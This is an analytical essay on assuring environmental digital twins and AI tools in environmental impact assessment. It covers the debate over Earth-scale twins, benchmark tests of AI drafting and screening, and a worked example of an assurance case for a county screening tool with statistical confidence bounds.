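| Part of the airspace case | What an environmental team could do |
|---|---|
| Separate comparisons for data, replay and prediction | Copy it, by checking rain measurements, the model of the valley and the flood forecast separately |
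| Predictions must beat the standard industry model | Copy it where a standard model exists, and otherwise compare with a simple forecast such as "no change" |
| Separate results for each aircraft type and manoeuvre | Copy it for each place and season that has enough data |
| A warning when conditions fall outside the tested range | Copy it, but expect the range to become outdated as the climate changes |
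| Ranges that should contain the real result 95% of the time | Copy it for daily forecasts, but not for rare floods or for habitats decades ahead |
| Records of more than 20 million flights | It has no equivalent for extreme events |
| Comparison with experienced controllers, and fixed distances between aircraft | It has no equivalent where experts disagree about what counts as acceptable harm |

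The largest difference is probably in feedback. Radar gives the airspace team a new position for each aircraft about every six seconds, so the team can discover a bad prediction almost at once. Air traffic also follows rules that people wrote and can enforce.

*Environmental Digital Twins*, a review of 121 studies from 2020 to 2025, found no twins that were ready for deployment. Calibration was among the most common technical problems, and studies in almost every field paid little attention to social and economic benefits.

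### The dispute over twins of the Earth

Some twins are meant to represent the whole planet. The European Union began one such project, Destination Earth, in 2022. Future Earth's *How 'Digital Twins' Help Us Better Understand Earth* suggests that governments could use these twins to study risks to food and water, energy providers to plan renewable power, and local authorities to prepare for disasters.

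Saltelli, Gigerenzer and colleagues, in *Bring digital twins back to Earth* (2024), doubt the science and the politics of digital twins of the Earth. Their scientific objection is that finer detail doesn't necessarily improve predictions. A model with smaller grid squares has to represent processes that a coarser one could ignore, such as differences in soil from field to field. Each new process adds uncertain numbers, which can interact and make the result less certain. Natural variations in the atmosphere and oceans can also last 50 years, which limits how precise any forecast can be.

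Supporters reply that weather forecasts have become more accurate as their resolution has increased. Saltelli and colleagues answer that forecasting the next few decades is a different task, because forests, crops and people will respond to the climate and to policies. Both arguments are reasonable, but the supporters' is stronger for forecasting a flood next Tuesday, which the team can soon check, and the critics' is stronger for forecasting farming in 2070.

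The developers of Destination Earth's climate twin are themselves cautious about resolution. In *Responses to the first review of the Climate DT manuscript*, which answers a journal's reviewers rather than these critics, they say that they are still comparing their simulations with conventional ones and want more solid evidence before claiming better results.

The critics also argue that simple rules can beat complex models when data are poor or conditions unstable. Google Flu Trends, which used large amounts of data, had twice the error of a rule that predicted next week's flu cases would equal this week's. This doesn't show that a simple rule would predict the climate well, but it is a good reason to compare every twin's predictions with those of a simple rule.

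The critics' political objection is that large models can make a dispute about values look like a technical problem. Developers tend to model what sensors can measure, so a twin of biodiversity may concentrate on detectable species and leave out threatened ones. It would also leave out political causes. For example, researchers blame the decline of pollinators partly on industry's influence over pesticide rules, which no sensor records. The critics would rather fund different kinds of models at independent institutions and collect knowledge from more sources, including Sámi reindeer herders.

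Some builders of digital twins have proposed chatbots that would let ordinary people question a twin in plain language. In *Digital Twins of the Earth Between Vision and Fiction*, Saltelli, Melsen and Puy (2025) call this "one obscurity shedding light on the other". A farmer who asked the chatbot about rainfall could not check the assumptions behind its answer.

The climate twin's developers concede much of the point about access. Outsiders can use the twin's data but can't run the twin or test its robustness, partly because of the computing power required and the rules for using the supercomputers. The developers agree that it is too early to judge whether the twin meets its aims of being equitable and credible. Their published examples are European, although they are also studying small islands elsewhere. They did work with some users from the start, and they run several climate models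 rather than one. But a single partnership operates all the models, which falls short of the independence the critics want.

The critics' evidence of harm is weaker than their evidence about access because it comes mainly from models in other areas, such as finance, insurance and the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than from a twin of the Earth. *Digital twins of the Earth* (2024), a more sympathetic article on water models, argues that the first twins allow "learning by doing". That is a fair reason to build them, provided that nobody relies on the early versions for important decisions, the way Seattle relied on its earthquake maps.

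### Can an assurance case question a model's purpose?

The draft accuracy pattern's only requirement for a twin's purpose is that it "has been clearly formulated and documented". A twin built to help trawlers find the last fish in a bay could meet this requirement and be very accurate. The pattern's notes describe validation as checking that the team is building the right system, but "right" here means right for the end users, who in this example are the trawler owners.

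Durden (2025), in *Environmental management using a digital twin*, starts more carefully. For a twin of a UK marine protected area, she first identifies the users and their requirements, then adjusts the proposed uses to fit the available data. This should prevent a team from building something nobody needs. This approach still favours people who will use the twin over those affected by the resulting decisions, unless the team deliberately includes both.

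Assurance cases can cover more than accuracy. The top claim of PRAISE is that using a system for its purpose is ethically acceptable, and a team could likewise make the Gemini principle of public good the goal claim for a digital twin. The team would then have to compare the twin with other ways of reaching the same end.

Suppose the council in the river valley has £2 million to spend. A twin would lengthen the flood warning for the town's 20,000 people from six hours to eight. For the same money, gauges and sirens upstream would give 3,000 villagers four hours' warning where they now have none. The twin adds 40,000 person-hours of warning and the sirens only 12,000. But six hours is already enough for most of the town to leave, while the villagers may be asleep when the water arrives, so the villagers could reasonably object to the twin. Their objection would not come up in an accuracy case,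 because the twin may be perfectly accurate. To support a claim that the twin is the best use of the money for people at risk from floods, the council would have to answer the objection.

Saltelli, Melsen and Puy similarly want people to judge models on both technical and normative quality. Normative quality includes whether a model helps people achieve their own goals, given their circumstances. Part of this can be expressed as property claims, such as claims about how many villagers receive a warning in time to leave. People also disagree about more fundamental questions, such as whether societies should try to manage nature through prediction and control. An assurance case can record that disagreement, but more evidence about the twin won't resolve it.

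The council should settle the claim about purpose before it signs the contract, because a team already hired to build a twin is unlikely to conclude that the money should go to sirens. The council should also pay someone chosen by the villagers to argue against the claim.

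## Applying the methods to AI in environmental impact assessment

Before building a flood wall, the council in the river valley may need an environmental impact assessment (EIA), the study of a project's environmental effects that many countries require before an authority can approve it. Consultants and authorities have begun to use AI in these studies, and a mistake can mean that nobody examines a harmful project until it is too late to change it. The methods for assuring the hospital's triage tool work well for AI that applies fixed rules, such as a legal limit on a project's size, but less well for AI that helps people decide which harms matter.

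### The stages of an assessment

The first stage is screening, in which the authority decides whether the wall needs a full assessment. Some countries list the activities that require one, often with thresholds such as the height of a dam, while others leave more to officials' discretion. If the wall needs one, the next stage is scoping, which means deciding which effects to study. Specialists then describe the present state of the river (the baseline), compare the wall with alternatives, including building nothing, and predict the effects of each. They judge which effects are significant and propose ways to reduce them.

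The developer, in this case the council, submits the findings in a report, which Americans call an environmental impact statement. The authority reviews the report and takes public comments on it before deciding. After construction, follow-up should show whether the predictions were right and whether the promised protections work.

*Natural language processing in impact assessment* (Hung, Kumar and Fischer, 2026) describes six uses of language AI: searching past documents, drafting, classifying documents, translating, detecting positive or negative opinions, and comparing texts. Other kinds of AI analyse images and measurements.

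| Stage | A use of AI | What an outsider should check |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Comparing a project description with legal thresholds | How many projects that need a full assessment the tool misses |
| Baseline and prediction | Counting animals in photographs | Whether the count is accurate in this habitat and season |
| Drafting | Writing sections from technical reports | Whether each figure matches its source |
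| Public consultation | Translating documents and sorting comments | Whether any objection disappears or changes its meaning |
| Review | Comparing a report with standards or earlier drafts | Whether officials also read the original |
| Follow-up | Analysing measurements as they arrive | Whether anyone acts when a measurement passes a limit |

Consultation is easy to get wrong. For example, software that sorts comments into positive and negative could count a resident as a supporter because she calls the wall a wonderful idea, even though she adds that it will push the water into her mother's village. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025), a paper on software for processing comments in US reviews, warns that misreading or ignoring people's concerns could lead to lawsuits and lost trust.

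### How far practice has changed

Bond and Dusík (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in impact assessment*, tried to distinguish actual use of AI from pilot studies and hopes. They searched the literature, drew on the 2025 conference of the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), and surveyed 20 people between 6 August and 22 September 2025. Respondents reported the most use in screening, and some early use in summarising an assessment's conclusions. They expected AI to save time and money and to shift practitioners from writing assessments to checking them. Some feared that junior staff would get less practice. That would weaken later assurance, because a check by someone who never learned to write an assessment is poor evidence that the assessment is sound.

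Regular use seems to be concentrated in a few organisations. The only respondent who said that AI was "always applied" at any stage came from a company that specialises in AI for this work. All but one of the "often applied" answers came from a working group on digital tools, whose members represent development banks and UN agencies.

Bond and Dusík approached that group, along with people who had presented AI applications at the conference and those who wrote IAIA's principles on AI, so they reached early adopters and specialists rather than typical consultants. Four respondents had co-written the principles with Bond and Dusík. Even a random sample of 20 would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the survey can't show how common AI is in EIA. It is better evidence of what experienced users worry about. In *From AI potentials to everyday practice*, Filipsen, Lyhne and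 Ravn Boess (2025) studied Danish practitioners because little was known about how people in the profession view AI in their daily work.

The US government has since spent $14 million on AI tools at three federal agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a set of tools that includes a search system for more than 140,000 past documents. In *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting*, the Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a conservation group, accepts that such a search system could help the public as well as agencies, but calls for public oversight to keep pace.

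American professionals disagree about using AI to draft reports. Conference slides from the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) list drafting full sections as a "frivolous" use of AI, and formatting or summarising large datasets as a meaningful one. The slides advise practitioners not to use any output they can't explain, verify and defend in a public record.

### A test of AI drafting

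The national laboratory and OpenAI tested drafting directly. In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues had AI agents redraft 102 sections of published US impact statements from the source documents. Nineteen experts prepared the instructions and marking criteria. Three AI models scored each draft from 1 to 5, where 3 meant partly correct, with some omissions or unclear points. The team presented the results in May 2026, but the models date from 2025.

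| Agent and model | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.54 | 3.47 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5 | 4.20 | 2.92 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.90 | 2.62 |

All three agents wrote more clearly than accurately, which is dangerous because a reviewer is less likely to suspect wrong figures in a well-written paragraph. Experts also scored drafts for 25 of the tasks, and the agents' overall averages ranged from 3.19 to 4.10. But the experts saw only the draft that the AI judges had rated highest of five, so someone who used the first draft should expect worse results. The experts ranked Gemini CLI above Codex CLI, while the AI judges ranked them the other way round. Acharya and colleagues note that newer models might do better.

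Experts had already chosen the relevant sources for the agents, an advantage that a real assessment may not provide. A council that wanted its wall approved might supply a favourable fish survey and leave out an unfavourable one. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that models may not detect incomplete, inconsistent or outdated sources unless someone tells them to check.

OpenAI also reports that the agents could cut drafting time by up to about 15%, and expects approval times for infrastructure to fall from months to weeks. The estimated cut in drafting time doesn't support that expectation. If drafting takes six months, a 15% reduction is about four weeks, and the public still needs time to read the report.

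### A test of AI screening

*Large Language Model-assisted EIA screening* (Cilliers, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a customised version of ChatGPT on South African projects. The test used two of South Africa's lists of activities that need an assessment, one with 67 smaller activities that need a basic assessment and one with 29 larger activities that need a full one. A project can involve several listed activities, and each needs its own authorisation. For example, a dam with a 15-metre-high wall that affects eight hectares of native vegetation can involve four. If the developer overlooks one, the whole project may be unlawful.

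The researchers gave the tool short descriptions of 20 real projects from 2018 and 2019. They compared its answers with the 87 listed activities in the projects' final reports, on the assumption that the people who originally screened the projects had been right. They then rewrote the tool's instructions twice, mentioning ChatGPT 4.0 as the version they used, and tested it again. It found about 53% of the activities with the first instructions, 59% with the second and 79% with the third. (The detailed results for the third version show 67 of 87, which is 77%.)

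The final figure is probably too high for new projects, because the researchers improved and tested the tool on the same 20 projects. They added specific advice on hatcheries, poultry farms and mining waste, all of which appeared in the test. Officials normally have technical reports as well as a short description, though, and the tool might have done better with those reports. The test dates from early 2025, so its error rates may not apply to current models.

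The percentages don't count false alarms. In 11 of the 20 projects, the third version named activities for which the developer hadn't applied. In ten of those projects, it had wrongly assumed facts such as the length of a sewage pipe. Cilliers and colleagues are too harsh in calling the first version's 53% "random at best". To find half of a project's activities by guessing, a tool would have to select about half of the 96 on the two lists.

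The public most needs the tool to recognise projects that require a full assessment. Fourteen of the 20 projects required one, and the third version found at least one of the relevant activities in 13 of them. It missed a wind farm that both earlier versions had recognised, so an update can raise the average and still introduce a serious error. With one miss in 14, the true miss rate could be as high as about 30%, at the 95% confidence level.

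Cilliers and colleagues left out a third list, which depends on location, because the tool would have needed maps to apply it. Without maps, it couldn't check whether a project was in a protected area. They concluded that the tool could support human screeners but couldn't work reliably alone. They stopped improving it when they judged that further development would take longer than screening by hand.

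### Turning principles and guidance into claims

*Principles for use of AI in IA* (Bingham, Bond and colleagues, 2025) sets out IAIA's eight voluntary principles. They cover human responsibility, transparency, approved methods, expert oversight, AI's limitations, vulnerable groups and privacy, users' competence, and the danger of training new models on AI-generated assessments. IAIA's *AI and Emerging Technology* page lists the document under "Best Practice", but the document treats best practice as a later stage, after people have enough experience with the principles.

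The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* gives more specific guidance. The Inspectorate handles planning appeals and examines major infrastructure proposals in England, and its guidance also applies to Wales. People who deliberately use AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, summarise documents or alter images must say what they used it for and what they checked, and take responsibility for the result. They don't have to mention spellcheckers. Each expert in a case makes a separate declaration. Improper use can count as unreasonable behaviour, and a party may have to pay costs for it.

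The claims below are illustrative. They apply some of these requirements to the flood wall.

| Requirement | Property claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IAIA: people remain responsible | A named officer reviews every decision not to require a full assessment and catches at least 18 of 20 planted errors | Signed decisions and the results of the test |
| IAIA: participants know that AI may analyse what they say | Every consultation notice states this, and anyone can ask for a person to read their comment instead | The notices, and test comments from volunteers |
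| IAIA: AI does not replace direct communication | Staff met each affected group before scoping ended, and the group confirmed the record of its views | Dated minutes with the group's corrections |
| Planning Inspectorate: experts declare substantial use of AI | Each declaration identifies the paragraphs that AI drafted and the checks that the expert made | Declarations compared with saved instructions and drafts |
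| Planning Inspectorate: councils supply original documents as well as summaries | An inspector can open every original comment, and a check of 100 comments finds no missing objection | The files and the checker's notes |

Two of these claims go further than the original requirements. Bingham and colleagues want participants to be able to withdraw if AI may analyse their input. A resident who distrusts the software would lose her say about the wall if she withdrew, so a human reader is a better alternative. The planted errors are needed because a signature shows only that an officer approved a decision. Hung and colleagues similarly argue that involving experts isn't enough unless the organisation lets them investigate problems and make changes.

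Declarations of AI use are also weak evidence unless someone checks them. The Planning Inspectorate's *FOI 2024046 use of AI in applications*, a reply to an October 2024 information request, reports no flagged uses of AI in applications for consent to construct works since January 2024. The guidance was less than a month old when the request was made, so the lack of declarations may be a poor indication of how many applicants used AI.

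Hung and colleagues think reviewers need to see the instructions and data behind an AI-generated document, because no known method can recover them from the text. The instructions can reveal bias, for instance if the council asked the AI to summarize only the wall's benefits. But an AI given good instructions can still write a false statement, so reviewers also need a source for every important fact.

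Members of the public also use AI, and Hung and colleagues have seen campaign groups use it to write objections to planning applications. The Planning Inspectorate allows this if people declare it, but warns that overuse can obscure their main points. If 500 similar letters say that bats live in the old mill beside the proposed wall, the authority has to find out whether that is true, even if AI wrote the letters.

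Authorities also need rules for their own use of AI. The Scottish Government's policy statement *Planning and Environmental Appeals* lets appeals staff use AI at their discretion for approved purposes. Some of Bond and Dusík's survey respondents feared that authorities might eventually leave the whole review to AI. An assurance case for the wall should therefore cover the authority's tools as well as the council's.

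### An assurance case for a screening tool

Suppose a county wants to use an AI tool to screen projects, and the supplier claims the tool misses at most 5% of the projects that need a full assessment. The outline below shows what a case for that claim might look like. All its details are invented.

- Goal claim: When planning officers use version 2 of the tool to screen projects in the county, it misses at most 5% of those that need a full assessment.
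  - Context: A project "needs" a full assessment if three independent assessors agree that it does, without seeing the tool's answer. The tool "misses" the project if it recommends no full assessment.
  - Strategy: Argue over the rules, the tool's performance, the data and the way officers use it.
    - Property claim 1 (rules): The tool applies every threshold in the current law.
    - Property claim 2 (performance): The true miss rate is at most 5%, at the 95% confidence level.
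      - Evidence: The tool recognised all 60 such projects in a test. The team chose them at random after it had finished the instructions.
      - Warrant: The assessors judged each project independently, and none of the projects had helped the team improve the tool.
      - Assumption: Future projects will resemble those in the test.
    - Property claim 3 (data): The tool has current records of protected sites and species near every project.
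    - Property claim 4 (use): An officer reads every project that the tool would exempt and can still require a full assessment.

If the true miss rate is r, the probability of no misses among 60 projects is (1 − r)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when r is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate. The test therefore narrowly supports the second property claim. A single miss would have raised the bound to about 7.7%.

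Suppose that only 20 of the 60 projects were in districts where few people have surveyed wildlife. With no misses among those 20, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 13.9%. The test can't support the 5% claim for these districts, which are also where the tool is most likely to fail. If nobody has looked for otters along a stream, the tool may treat the lack of records as a sign that no otters live there.

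The bound for the 40 projects in well-surveyed districts is about 7.2%, so the team couldn't make the 5% claim for those districts separately either. The test supports the claim only as an average for the whole county, and only while the mix of projects stays the same. If the tool missed no projects in well-surveyed districts and 12% in the others, it would still have about an 8% chance of a perfect result on the 20 test projects in poorly surveyed districts. Its average miss rate would be 4% for the test's mix of projects, but would rise to 6% if half of next year's projects were in poorly surveyed districts. People and wildlife in those districts would bear all the harm.

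To support the claim in the poorly surveyed districts, the team would need 59 projects there with no misses, or 93 with one. Few rural districts have that many large projects in a year. Until the team has that evidence, the county should send an ecologist to every proposed site in these districts, whatever the tool recommends.

The case also needs a separate limit on false alarms, because a tool that demanded a full assessment of every project would never miss one that needed it. The three assessors should also examine a random sample of projects that officials exempted. If the team tested the tool only on projects that officials had sent for full assessment, it would never learn about those they had wrongly exempted.

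Much of the triage case also applies here. The claims have the same structure, and investigators can trace a screening decision back through the officer, the tool's version, the project description and the law in force that day. Residents can challenge a wrong input, just as the patient's daughter could challenge his breathing rate. Cilliers and colleagues recommend that a tool prompt its user for missing facts instead of filling them in with assumptions. The decision log should also mark any assumption, so that a resident who knows the length of the pipe can correct it.

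### Where the triage approach breaks down

Whether a project's effects are significant depends partly on what people value, so no later event can prove it, whereas the hospital could eventually find out which patients had deteriorated. One assessor may accept the loss of a small wood to make a town safer, while another may not. Suppose all three assessors agree that 60 projects need a full assessment, and two of the three think another 30 do. The tool identifies all of the 60 and 20 of the 30. Its miss rate is zero if only unanimous judgements count, and 10 out of 90, or 11%, if a majority is enough.

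More testing can't settle which definition is right. The county should publicly choose one before the test, report the result under both, and let officers decide the disputed cases themselves. Developers will usually prefer the unanimous rule because it exempts more projects. Residents may reasonably argue that disagreement among experts is a reason to study a project more closely.

Cumulative effects cause a different problem, because screening tools usually examine one project at a time. Suppose a full assessment is compulsory for any solar farm that clears at least 20 hectares, and three companies each propose to clear 19 hectares of the same grassland. The tool correctly exempts all three, although together they would clear 57 hectares. If the grassland covers 400 hectares and a rare bird needs 350 to survive there, it could survive any two of the farms but not all three. Some practitioners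 hope that AI will make such effects easier to analyse. The tool would need a register of existing and proposed projects to do this, and the assurance case would need a claim about the whole grassland. Someone would also have to decide which company must change its plans.

Local and Indigenous knowledge may not be in any document the tool can search. Bingham and colleagues warn about places with little digitised information and about inattention to tacit knowledge and cultural values. A fishing community may know which pool the fish use in dry years, or where its ancestors are buried. The county can't fix this just by adding the information to a database, because the community may have good reasons to keep a grave's location secret.

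This conflicts with the usual demand that outsiders be able to inspect the evidence. The community could choose a trusted person to check whether the route of the wall avoids every place of concern. The assurance case would record who confirmed this and under what rules, without revealing the places. The community should also control whether anyone may use its knowledge to train AI.

Under the PRAISE standard, a use is acceptable if no affected party could reasonably reject it, but some affected parties, such as otters and people who will be born in 2080, can't object themselves. Human representatives can speak for them, but two ecologists might disagree about whether to remove foxes to protect birds that nest on the ground. Future people are no easier to represent, since they might value a natural river more than present residents do, or might need the wall more.

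Measurable limits are more useful here than a claim that a representative agreed. The authority might require that the number of breeding otters along the river not fall below its baseline for more than two years. For future residents, it might reject designs that nobody could later remove or adapt. People still have to choose these limits, so the case should name who chose them and record the objections. An advocate for the river would also need money for independent surveys, because without them she could only comment on the council's data.

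### What EIA can teach AI assurance

Ayling and Chapman criticised AI impact assessments for lacking features that are routine in EIA, such as public participation. EIA's history shows that these features can be formally present and still be weak.

In many countries developers pay for the assessments of their own projects, so a consultant who wants more work has a reason to call a harm minor. Acharya and colleagues note that federal agencies, or contractors under their direction, have historically prepared most US impact statements. But many agencies now have, or are developing, procedures for reviewing documents that developers write, and Acharya and colleagues expect this practice to grow. A company that pays for an audit of its own AI system creates the same conflict of interest. In both cases, it would be better for the developer to pay into a fund that an independent body uses to hire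 the assessor.

A review can also lose its independence if the developer and the authority use the same AI. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is extending its search tools to help the public and companies prepare permit documents. Suppose a developer's AI omits ten of a project's important effects. A reviewer who catches eight of them misses two. If the authority reviews the report with the same model, it may miss all ten for the same reason the developer's AI did. An authority should therefore find out which model the developer used, and have people look for missing effects before they see either model's output.

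*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* cites research that found public participation had a statistically significant role in shaping US environmental reviews. But according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, several US agencies issued new procedures on 3 July 2025 that generally limit opportunities for public comment and make publishing draft impact statements optional. People affected by AI systems often have no legal right to participate, so their participation depends on the organisation's goodwill. A hospital could make participation more secure by writing the patients' panel into its contract with the supplier and giving the panel a right to see the draft assurance case before the hospital commits to the tool.

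Courts can stop a project over a flawed EIA, whereas an AI auditor usually can't stop a system. Cilliers and colleagues report that screening causes more court cases than any other stage in many jurisdictions. NAEP counted 15 US cases about environmental assessments, which are shorter than full impact statements. The agencies won nine outright, lost two and partly won four. However, courts mostly examine whether an authority followed the correct procedure, so an assessment can survive a legal challenge even if its predictions are wrong. The threat of a lawsuit may also encourage authors to write longer reports rather than better ones.

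Only follow-up can show whether the predictions were right, and it seems to be the weakest part of EIA. Bond and Dusík quote two practitioners, Fitzgerald and Taylor, who describe an "ongoing (and embarrassing) paucity of impact monitoring" in the public sources that AI can draw on. This is expert opinion rather than measurement, but it points to a serious problem for AI. A model trained on thousands of old reports learns the predictions in them. If nobody recorded what happened afterwards, the model may repeat the same mistakes. Reports written with AI's help may then become training data for the next model, a danger that the last of IAIA's principles addresses.

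The remedy is to arrange the follow-up before approval, while the authority can still refuse. The council might predict that, in a flood of a stated size, the wall will raise the water in the village across the river by no more than five centimetres. The authority could require a gauge there, name the person who must publish the readings, and hold a deposit that pays for repairs if the prediction proves wrong. A hospital could likewise withhold part of the price of a triage tool until an outside reviewer has checked the first year's results for patients the tool scored as low risk.
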